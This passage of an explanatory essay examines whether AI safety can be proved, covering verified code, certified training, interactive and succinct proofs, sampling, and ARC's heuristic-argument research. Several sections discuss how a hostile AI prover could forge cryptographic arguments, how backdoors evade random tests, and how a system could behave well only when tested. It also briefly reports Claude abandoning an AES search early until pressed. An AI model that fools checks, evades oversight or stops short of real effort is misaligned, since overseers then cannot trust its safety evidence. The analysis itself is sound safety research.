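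The trick works for a property that the system can test on each output as it runs, if the system also has a harmless output to fall back on. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but an aircraft may have no steering command that is harmless in every situation. The trick doesn't work for robustness, which depends on comparing the outputs for different inputs. For most of the harms people worry about, nobody has a quick test to put at the end of the network.

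### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee worked out how an operating system could safely run a program from a stranger. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system works out from the program what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If someone alters the program, what needs proving changes too, so the old proof passes only if it also proves that the altered program obeys the policy.

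Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code in 1996 on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and afterwards the filters ran at full speed without further safety checks.

The stranger has to write the proof but can also choose the program. Suppose a program looks up item i in a list of 100, and i comes from a long calculation. It may be hard to prove that i always lies between 1 and 100. The stranger can instead insert a test just before the lookup that stops the program if i is out of range, which makes the proof trivial.

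Tegmark and Omohundro would give AI the same freedom by having it write the program together with the proof, so if it can't prove one design safe, it can try another. They would also build the checker into hardware, so that a graphics processor can run only programs with a valid proof. A safe system would then never run if nobody could find its proof, and society would lose its benefits unless another system with a proof could provide them.

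### From a network to a program

Tegmark and Omohundro expect conventional programs to replace neural networks in most powerful deployed systems without loss of performance. They argue that networks succeed because they learn well, and that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it just as efficiently. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares this to asking the inventor of a new way to fly a rocket for the code and verifying it, instead of putting the inventor at the controls.

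Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested this step in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward, on 62 simple tasks. An automated procedure then simplified each network, translated its internal state into bits or whole numbers, and searched for formulas that reproduced its behaviour. The procedure produced a working Python program for 32 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without using a network, solved 30. The procedure solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43.

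One task was to add two binary numbers, and the procedure recovered the method that children learn for decimal numbers, with a carry. At each position, the program takes digits a and b and the carry c, and produces a digit s and a new carry c′ such that

a + b + c = s + 2c′

There are only eight combinations of a, b and c to check. Multiplying the equation for each position by that position's value (1, 2, 4, and so on) and adding the results cancels all the carries except the last, which becomes the leading digit of the answer. This proves that the program adds numbers of any length correctly. For 64-bit numbers, eight cases and a line of algebra cover about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs.

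The developer can discard the network after distilling it into code, so nobody has to prove that the program matches the network. If the translation is faulty, the program fails its own safety proof. This makes distillation less demanding than the interpretability proofs, which have to account for nearly every weight.

But a network that adds binary numbers is much simpler than a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need at least human-level intelligence to turn most of its own knowledge into code, and some researchers would consider that too late. They hope that a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first one's weights. In his talk, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. He observes that cats can't write programs and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know,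 but he offers no measurements for networks.

Some of a language model's knowledge probably consists of facts and exceptions that no short algorithm generates. A program could store these in a large table, and a proof about the program can stay short if it doesn't depend on the table's contents. Such a proof could show that the program never reads outside its own memory, but not that its medical advice is harmless, because that depends on the table's entries.

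### Software that AI has written and proved

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. One task is the addition problem above, where the specification requires the output to be a string of binary digits whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values. Because the model writes both the program and the proof, it can change the program to make the proof easier. Dafny and Verus (which works on the widely used language Rust) verify programs semi-automatically, while Lean needs more of the proof spelled out.

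| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark quoted the last column in his talk in November 2025. Each model usually had five attempts, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The models had little trouble writing programs and failed mainly on the proofs. Even with ten attempts, only 48.4% of the 62 tasks about arithmetic on large numbers, which include binary addition, were solved by at least one model in Dafny, compared with 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Rust.

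On an older test, DafnyBench, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model and 96% for all the models together. That test is easier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the program already exists and the model only has to restore missing hints for the verifier.

All these figures come from 2025 models. By May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero were translating deployed cryptographic code into Lean and having AI systems prove it correct (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026).

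Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Developers test these libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether they crash. Claude replaced these tests with proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and show that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the results with its small trusted kernel.

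According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proofs are wordy, at about 33 lines per instruction, but they are far shorter than a table of all possible inputs. A 64-megabyte input has more than 500 million bits, so the table would have more than 2^500,000,000 rows. The programs have short proofs because their programmers had reasons for thinking each step was safe, and Claude could find those reasons or supply its own.

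Where the reasons were wrong, Claude changed the program. It found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a common library for reading structured text. Some targets still had no proof. The guarantee also depends on a model of the processor and Linux, and assumes the program runs as a single thread.

Tegmark said in his talk that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. A year later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proved key security properties of Signal's core library without changing its code. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which state the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

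Someone still has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification and modelling the system are now the bottleneck.

These results remove much of the doubt about whether AI can prove ordinary software correct. They don't show whether ordinary software can do what a large network does, because they cover programs that people already knew how to write, such as a file reader and an encrypted messenger.

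### Training a network to be easy to certify

Developers can train a neural network so that a simple kind of proof works. Given an image and a limit on how much each pixel can change, interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound for every other class, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network and needs no case splitting.

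On a normally trained network, the ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything. Certified training adds a penalty for wide ranges, so the network learns to classify images in a way that keeps the ranges narrow. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported some of the best results for this approach in 2023, using a branch-and-bound verifier to complete proofs when the ranges alone were too wide.

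| Images | Largest change to each pixel value, as a share of the full range | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1/10 | 99% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 80% | 63% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 53% | 35% |

Requiring proofs barely lowers accuracy on digits. On photographs, normally trained networks reach more than 95% accuracy, so requiring proofs lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points for the smaller change and 42 for the larger one.

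Making a network robust might lower its accuracy even without a proof, so it helps to compare these networks with ones trained only to withstand attacks. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified 94% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and still got 74% right under a standard set of attacks with changes of up to 8/255. That is more than twice the 35% in the table. The comparison is imperfect, because stronger attacks might lower the 74% and this network was much larger and had more training data. Still, it suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from requiring a proof.

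### Proving each action safe

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest leaving the network as a black box and requiring a proof for each action it recommends. Each proof then covers one action in one situation, so its length does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

Proving that an action is safe still requires proving something about every case, but the cases are possibilities in the world model instead of inputs to the network. An action is safe if the outcome is acceptable for every state of the world consistent with the sensor readings, and for every way events could develop from there.

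The worst case is also just as bad. Suppose the world contains n hidden switches, and the world model predicts that the action causes harm exactly when the switches satisfy a formula. The action is then safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so if NP ≠ coNP, some safe actions have no short safety proof.

In practice, the length of a safety proof depends a lot on how many steps ahead it has to cover. If four things can happen at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories over five steps and about 10^30 over fifty. If a system requires a new proof before every step, each proof only has to cover the next few possibilities, provided that each step leaves the system with a safe option.

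For example, a car might approach a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second and a checker that reviews its actions every tenth of a second. At speed v, its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 metres at its current speed. The network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. Over the next tenth of a second, the car would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second, from which it would need another 10.404 metres to stop. The checker therefore allows the action if the obstacle is more than 11.414 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

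If the sensors give only a range for the speed, the checker can use the highest possible value, because a higher speed always means a longer stopping distance. One calculation covers the entire range. A general proof, written once, shows that a car that can stop now can still stop after any approved action. A million actions then need a million lines of arithmetic, with no need to check every possible history separately.

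Short-horizon proofs rely on the machine being able to stop safely, but many of the actions that worry AI safety researchers are irreversible. When a laboratory synthesises a DNA sequence or a company publishes a program, the harm may come months later, and there may be no way to undo the release. The proof then has to cover those months and allow for what other people might do during them.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

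Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique of these proposals that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for the processes that matter, such as the effect of a new virus on the human body. Even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use them.

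Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible, so nobody needs a method that can verify software in general, which people often object does not exist. He applied the same reasoning to physical systems, arguing that the basic laws behind everyday phenomena are known and that each branch of engineering has its own simplified models and rules for safe design.

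Omohundro's reply answers the theorem about proof length well, because the theorem concerns the hardest systems and engineers would choose easier ones. The reply also works for computer chips and locks, which people design to behave in simple, predictable ways. But nobody designed the human body to be verifiable. It has around 7 × 10^27 atoms, so a statement with even one number for each would exceed the storage of all the world's computers. A usable proof has to rely on a simplified model of the body, which again raises Dickson's question of whether the model is accurate.

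Software verification has a similar problem when the harm happens in another system. A developer can prove that a program resists attack by considering only that program. But to prove that the program's harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database, the developer would need a model of that database, including the flaw.

When another participant asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focusing on infrastructure. He wants software, cryptography and hardware that even a hostile AI cannot break into, along with firm limits on the computing power AIs can use. This is a more modest goal than proving a general AI is safe, and the proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries are progress towards it. But as Omohundro acknowledged, an AI could look for resources outside the protected infrastructure.

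### Can systems with short proofs be as capable?

The case for designing around the limit depends on whether systems with short safety proofs can be as capable as the best systems without them. If they can, developers lose little by rejecting every system they cannot prove safe. If they can't, requiring proofs will also hold back what AI can do.

Complexity theory offers a partial answer. A single network can handle every 3SAT formula with n variables if it has an extra input for each possible clause that switches the clause on or off. When the switches are set to an unsatisfiable formula, the output stays below the threshold whatever the other inputs are. Clipping the output doesn't help, because the network must still reach the threshold for satisfiable formulas.

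Suppose a designer found, for each n, another system of polynomial size that computes the same function and has short proofs of all these statements. Anyone who had that system could then give a short proof that any unsatisfiable formula with n variables is unsatisfiable. Chee Yap showed in 1983 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level, which most theorists consider almost as implausible as NP equaling coNP. It would not quite make NP equal to coNP, because someone first has to supply the right system for each n.

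So, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some functions that small networks can compute cannot be implemented by any polynomial-size network or program whose bounds all have short proofs. Redesigning a network therefore cannot always give all its bounds short proofs without changing what it computes.

A developer can settle for much less than this, because a useful assistant doesn't have to match an existing network on every input, and its users need proofs of a few properties, not of every true bound. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this is achievable for the abilities people want from AI. Verified software can match unverified software at tasks that programmers already understand, but image classifiers lose a good deal of accuracy when they are trained to have provable properties. Nobody has yet written a conventional program that rivals a language model, even without a proof.

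Tegmark and Omohundro consider provable safety worth a great deal of inconvenience and expense, and ask whether human survival justifies spending 1 trillion or 50 trillion dollars. But if provable systems turn out to be weaker, developers will have a reason to skip the proof. Proofs would then have to be required of every developer, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to enforce the requirement.

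## Checks that are not ordinary proofs

The limit that follows from NP ≠ coNP applies to fixed, written proofs read by a checker that never makes a mistake. A regulator could instead question the prover, accept a tiny chance of error, or settle for evidence weaker than a proof. These checks avoid the limit on length, but each has its own drawback.

### Questioning the prover

In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover a series of questions, chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the statement being proved. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

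In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that every true coNP statement has an interactive proof with a short conversation. Their method, the sum-check protocol, lets a checker confirm how many assignments satisfy a formula without counting them. Take the earlier formula with four clauses. Each clause becomes a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails:

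- u or v: u + v − uv
- if u, then w: 1 − u + uw
- if v, then w: 1 − v + vw
- not w: 1 − w

Let F(u, v, w) be the product of the four. It is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at any other, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the eight values of F add up to 0. The prover claims that the sum is 0.

In the first round, the prover adds up F over all truth values of v and w but keeps u as a variable, which gives a polynomial in u. The checker confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number for u, such as 5, and the polynomial's value there becomes the prover's next claim. The other rounds do the same for v and w.

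| Round | Polynomial from the prover | What the checker confirms | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁(u) = u − u² | g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0 | u = 5 | −20 |
| 2 | g₂(v) = −20 + 36v − 16v² | g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −20 | v = 3 | −56 |
| 3 | g₃(w) = −7(5w − 4)(3w − 2)(1 − w) | g₃(0) + g₃(1) = −56 | w = 2 | 168 |

Every variable now has a value, so the checker can compute F(5, 3, 2) itself. The four factors are −7, 6, 4 and −1, and their product is 168, as claimed.

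Dropping the clause "not w" shows why cheating fails. The formula then has three satisfying assignments, and the true first polynomial is 1 + 2u − u². A prover who claims that the total is 0 has to send a different polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 0. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. Unless the checker happens to pick one of those points, the prover's next claim is also false, and the prover faces the same problem in the next round. If the checker never picks a point where the polynomials agree, its own calculation at the end exposes the prover.

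In practice the arithmetic is done modulo a prime larger than 2^n for n variables, which keeps the numbers short and ensures that a positive count can't become zero. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the prover and verifier exchange less than 2 megabytes in total, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10^−296. This bound doesn't depend on the prover's abilities, because even a superhuman AI has to send each polynomial before it learns the next random number.

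In the same year, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs therefore also exist for statements about backdoors and about controllers that run in a loop with limited precision.

### Why the conversation is not a short proof

A record of the conversation would be short, but it wouldn't contradict the limit, because it proves nothing to someone who wasn't there. In the example with three satisfying assignments, if the prover knows in advance that the checker will pick u = 5, it can send 6 − 14u + 2u², whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and −6. At u = 5, both this polynomial and the true one equal −14. The prover can then answer every later question truthfully, and the checker accepts a false claim.

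Each regulator therefore has to hold its own conversation, or trust that whoever chose the random numbers did so after seeing the polynomials. The conversation also needs many rounds, because sum-check uses one for each variable, though a computer can easily handle a thousand short rounds. If a fixed number of rounds, such as ten, were enough for every coNP statement, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, by the theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos mentioned earlier.

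The prover has the harder job. For the formula with 1,000 variables, the obvious way to find the first polynomial is to add up F over all 2^999 assignments of the other variables. The counting algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is faster in theory, but Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer. Explaining why the formula is unsatisfiable would not be enough either, because that would settle the polynomial's values only at 0 and 1, and the checker also tests it at other numbers.

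Better protocols may exist, but none can let the prover run in polynomial time on every input unless NP ⊆ BPP. If one did, anyone could run the prover and checker together as a fast randomised program for deciding satisfiability. Interaction removes the need for a long written proof, but the prover may still have to do a calculation that no AI can carry out.

### Compressing a long proof

Sometimes the prover can write out a proof that is too long for anyone else to read. Joe Kilian in 1992 and Silvio Micali in 1994 showed how cryptography can help check such a proof. Their method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Different pieces of data can have the same fingerprint, but finding two that do should be infeasible.

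1. The prover writes out the long proof and re-encodes it with so much redundancy that a single false step causes errors in many places.
2. It divides the result into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each block, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint is left. It sends this one to the checker.
3. The checker picks blocks at random. The prover reveals them, along with the fingerprints that connect them to the one it sent.

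Suppose the encoded proof has a trillion blocks, and a spot check that reads three of them misses a false proof at most half the time. The chance that a false proof passes 100 spot checks is then at most 2^−100. The checker reads 300 blocks, each with 40 fingerprints, for a total of about 400 kilobytes.

The prover can also avoid the conversation by using the last fingerprint to generate the "random" choices. The result is a short file, called a succinct argument, that anyone can check later. The file can identify the network by a fingerprint of its weights, so the checker doesn't have to read a trillion weights. With additional cryptography, the developer can also keep the weights secret. Someone still has to confirm that the deployed network has that fingerprint.

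Somebody still has to produce the whole long proof, and creating the argument usually takes much more computation than checking that proof once. The extra computation could be worthwhile for something like the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis if thousands of people wanted to check it. But this approach would not help with the branch-and-bound proof of the parity network, which nobody can write out.

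### What a superhuman prover could do to the cryptography

Succinct arguments are called arguments rather than proofs because false statements can have them too. If NP ≠ coNP, some unsafe networks must have arguments that the checker accepts. The method can compress even an exponentially long proof, so every safe network has a short accepted argument. If no unsafe network had one, the arguments would form a polynomially bounded proof system, which NP ≠ coNP rules out. The client therefore relies on nobody being able to find an accepted argument for an unsafe network.

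Succinct arguments give up much of what made AI provers attractive. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that even a hostile superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem. But a prover that is good enough at breaking cryptography could use a succinct argument to get an unsafe system approved.

When a fingerprint determines the spot checks, the prover can also keep altering unimportant details of a false proof, getting a new set of checks each time, until the proof passes. If each attempt has a 2^−100 chance of success, a data centre making 10^21 attempts a second would need about 40 years. Another 28 spot checks would raise that to roughly 11 billion years, so this weakness is easy to fix. A flaw in the hash function would be more serious.

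AI systems have begun to find flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field, and the work cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

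The same model sped up the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. It improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for succinct arguments, by less than a factor of ten. Claude at first reported that there was nothing to find in AES, and kept looking only because a researcher pressed it. An AI's failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the AI has made a serious effort.

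Anthropic's next findings concerned lattice cryptography, which is already in use. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some problems about them seem hard even for quantum computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that practical systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make them more efficient, and that the best practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices.

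Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic said the findings made it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. Anthropic still called them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available" and saw no practical threat. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research, and Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier.

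*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential. The standards use n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, but CIRG estimates that the attack would need well over 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest versions, because of the constants hidden in the O(...). CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will reach real systems.

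Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case that these lattices are secure. The undetectable backdoors described earlier depend on unstructured lattices, so those backdoors are no easier to find than before. Succinct arguments can also avoid lattices and rely only on hash functions. No published evidence suggests that today's AI could forge an argument based on a standard modern hash function.

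But the evidence covers only known attacks. A hostile prover would have no reason to reveal one it had found, and in the case of HAWK, years of expert review missed a weakness that an AI found in days. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and a regulator could similarly ask for two arguments based on unrelated hash functions. For the most important systems, if the full proof is short enough for a data centre to read, the regulator could have one check it once, which would remove the need for cryptography.

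### Testing on random inputs

Sampling needs no proof at all. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million, on average. It passes N independent random tests with probability

(1 − 10^−6)^N

which falls to 1% when N is 4,605,168. So if about 4.6 million random inputs all give safe outputs, the failure rate is below one in a million with 99% confidence. This means that a network with a failure rate of one in a million or more would pass such a test at most 1% of the time.

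The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so the toy network needs as many as a language model with a trillion weights. For a failure rate of p, about 4.6/p tests are needed, so a rate of one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion tests.

Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions a day could fail a thousand times a day. A test result also applies only to inputs like the ones tested. People may later use the system differently, and a system that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well only in the tests.

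Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose a network has a backdoor that is triggered when 64 particular input bits have the right values. The chance that 4.6 million random tests include the trigger is about one in four trillion, but an attacker who knows it needs only one attempt. Random testing would also be useless on a network that encodes a logic puzzle with a single solution.

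Sum-check and succinct arguments also use random samples, but they need only a few. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so checking a random point almost always exposes a false claim. The redundant encoding of a long proof likewise spreads each error over many blocks. An ordinary neural network doesn't spread its errors this way, so it can be unsafe on one input and safe on all the others.

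### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is looking for something between a sample and a proof, which it calls a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection between them. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

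In the four-clause formula, for example, ¾ of the eight assignments satisfy "u or v", ¾ satisfy each of the two "if" clauses, and ½ satisfy "not w". If the clauses were independent, about 1.7 assignments (8 × ¾ × ¾ × ¾ × ½) would satisfy all four.

Someone then points out that once w is false, the "if" clauses require u and v to be false. Each of those clauses then holds with probability ½ instead of ¾, so the estimate drops to 8 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ¾ = 0.75. It drops to 0, which is correct, when someone also points out that "u or v" fails if u and v are both false.

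Each observation is easy to check, but the estimate is never final, because the next observation could raise or lower it. However, nobody has to rule out every possible connection. People making a heuristic argument can assume that small errors mostly cancel unless there is a known reason why they don't. This assumption would remove much of the slack in the compact proofs about small transformers.

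ARC wants such explanations for entire networks and doesn't require that people can understand them. A program would use them to estimate the probability of rare failures or to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

This plan works only if networks have explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of π instead of 10%, for example, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

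A circuit is reversible if every gate is, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Consider reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Call such a circuit zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes V accept
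- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. The wiring is random, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

A zero-avoiding circuit is an outrageous coincidence in that a random shuffle of all bit strings would be very unlikely to have the same property. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and under a random shuffle each would have a 2^−n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We would expect 2^n such cases, and the probability of none is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, with only 30 bits, that is already around 10^−445.

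Some circuits are zero-avoiding for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones, and the advice could simply be that the circuit flips every bit. According to the conjecture, every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that short advice can convey to V.

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property that the output is always 1. That version was too easy because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. In the final version, only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs would show that a typical random circuit lacks the property, so sampling doesn't work for large n.

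### How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-complete. For a formula with n variables, one can build a reversible circuit that reads an assignment from its first n bits and flips its last n bits unless the assignment satisfies the formula. An input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when its assignment satisfies the formula. The circuit is therefore zero-avoiding exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

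If V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, the advice would be a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC's version is much weaker, since V only has to reject 99% of random circuits. The conjecture could therefore be true even if NP ≠ coNP, but V would then have to accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding, because otherwise it would be a polynomially bounded proof system.

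ARC gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of such outputs is one, so the circuit has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, of being zero-avoiding. V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that are zero-avoiding, but their only known structure is that the first n bits stay the same. The other 63% share that structure, so V will presumably accept them as well.

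In a safety check, each of these mistakes would let an unsafe system pass. They would be rare among random circuits, but an untrusted designer could deliberately pick a system from such a family. The 99% in the conjecture covers only random circuits, so it gives no protection against this. ARC's approach is therefore better suited to networks from an honest training process than to systems from a hostile AI.

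### Objections to the conjecture

One objection is that if you look for enough patterns, some unlikely ones will turn up for no reason. Hilton, who works at ARC, replies that how surprising a pattern is must be weighed against the length of its description. About a thousand possibilities can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, around 10 will be true. The principle is supposed to apply only when coincidences occur much more often than this.

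A zero-avoiding circuit might also have no structure. Polynomial-size circuits are so few compared with e^(2^n) that one wouldn't expect any to be zero-avoiding by chance, but nobody can rule it out. For this reason ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. It still hopes to find a particular V that probably works. A regulator would then rely on a checker that nobody could prove correct, unlike the verified checkers for Lean.

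*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions, in which V errs less often than the 99% figure allows. But there is a limit to how far V's error rate could fall. There are exponentially many circuits of a given size, but still a finite number. If V wrongly accepted a smaller share of them than one divided by that number, it would wrongly accept none, and NP would equal coNP.

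Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be hard to find. ARC thinks advice only slightly longer than the circuit is probably enough, which would be manageable for a large network. But ARC would still need a method for finding the advice, perhaps by building up the explanation while the network trains. An AI that is good at search could help find the advice in the same way it helps find proofs.

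### Progress in 2025 and 2026

ARC's recent work focuses on estimates that can be compared with sampling. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. One method searched for inputs that lead to the rare output, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search method did best, which was not encouraging for ARC because its plan depends on understanding a network's internals.

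Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in the same year that some method based on a network's internals can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour. A single ReLU shows why this might be true. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling to within a typical error of 0.001 takes about 340,000 samples.

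In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input nearly follows a bell curve, and you can work out the averages layer by layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a sample-free method for estimating the average error of such networks (an MLP is a basic layered network like the toy example). The method is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

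These networks are at initialisation, before any training. Training makes the weights depend on each other, and an estimate that ignored those dependencies could be badly wrong, so a method for trained networks would have to find and describe them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists other missing pieces. One is a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people send to ChatGPT, which are known only through examples and follow no simple formula. Another is a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are. Any proof of safety would need a similar specification.
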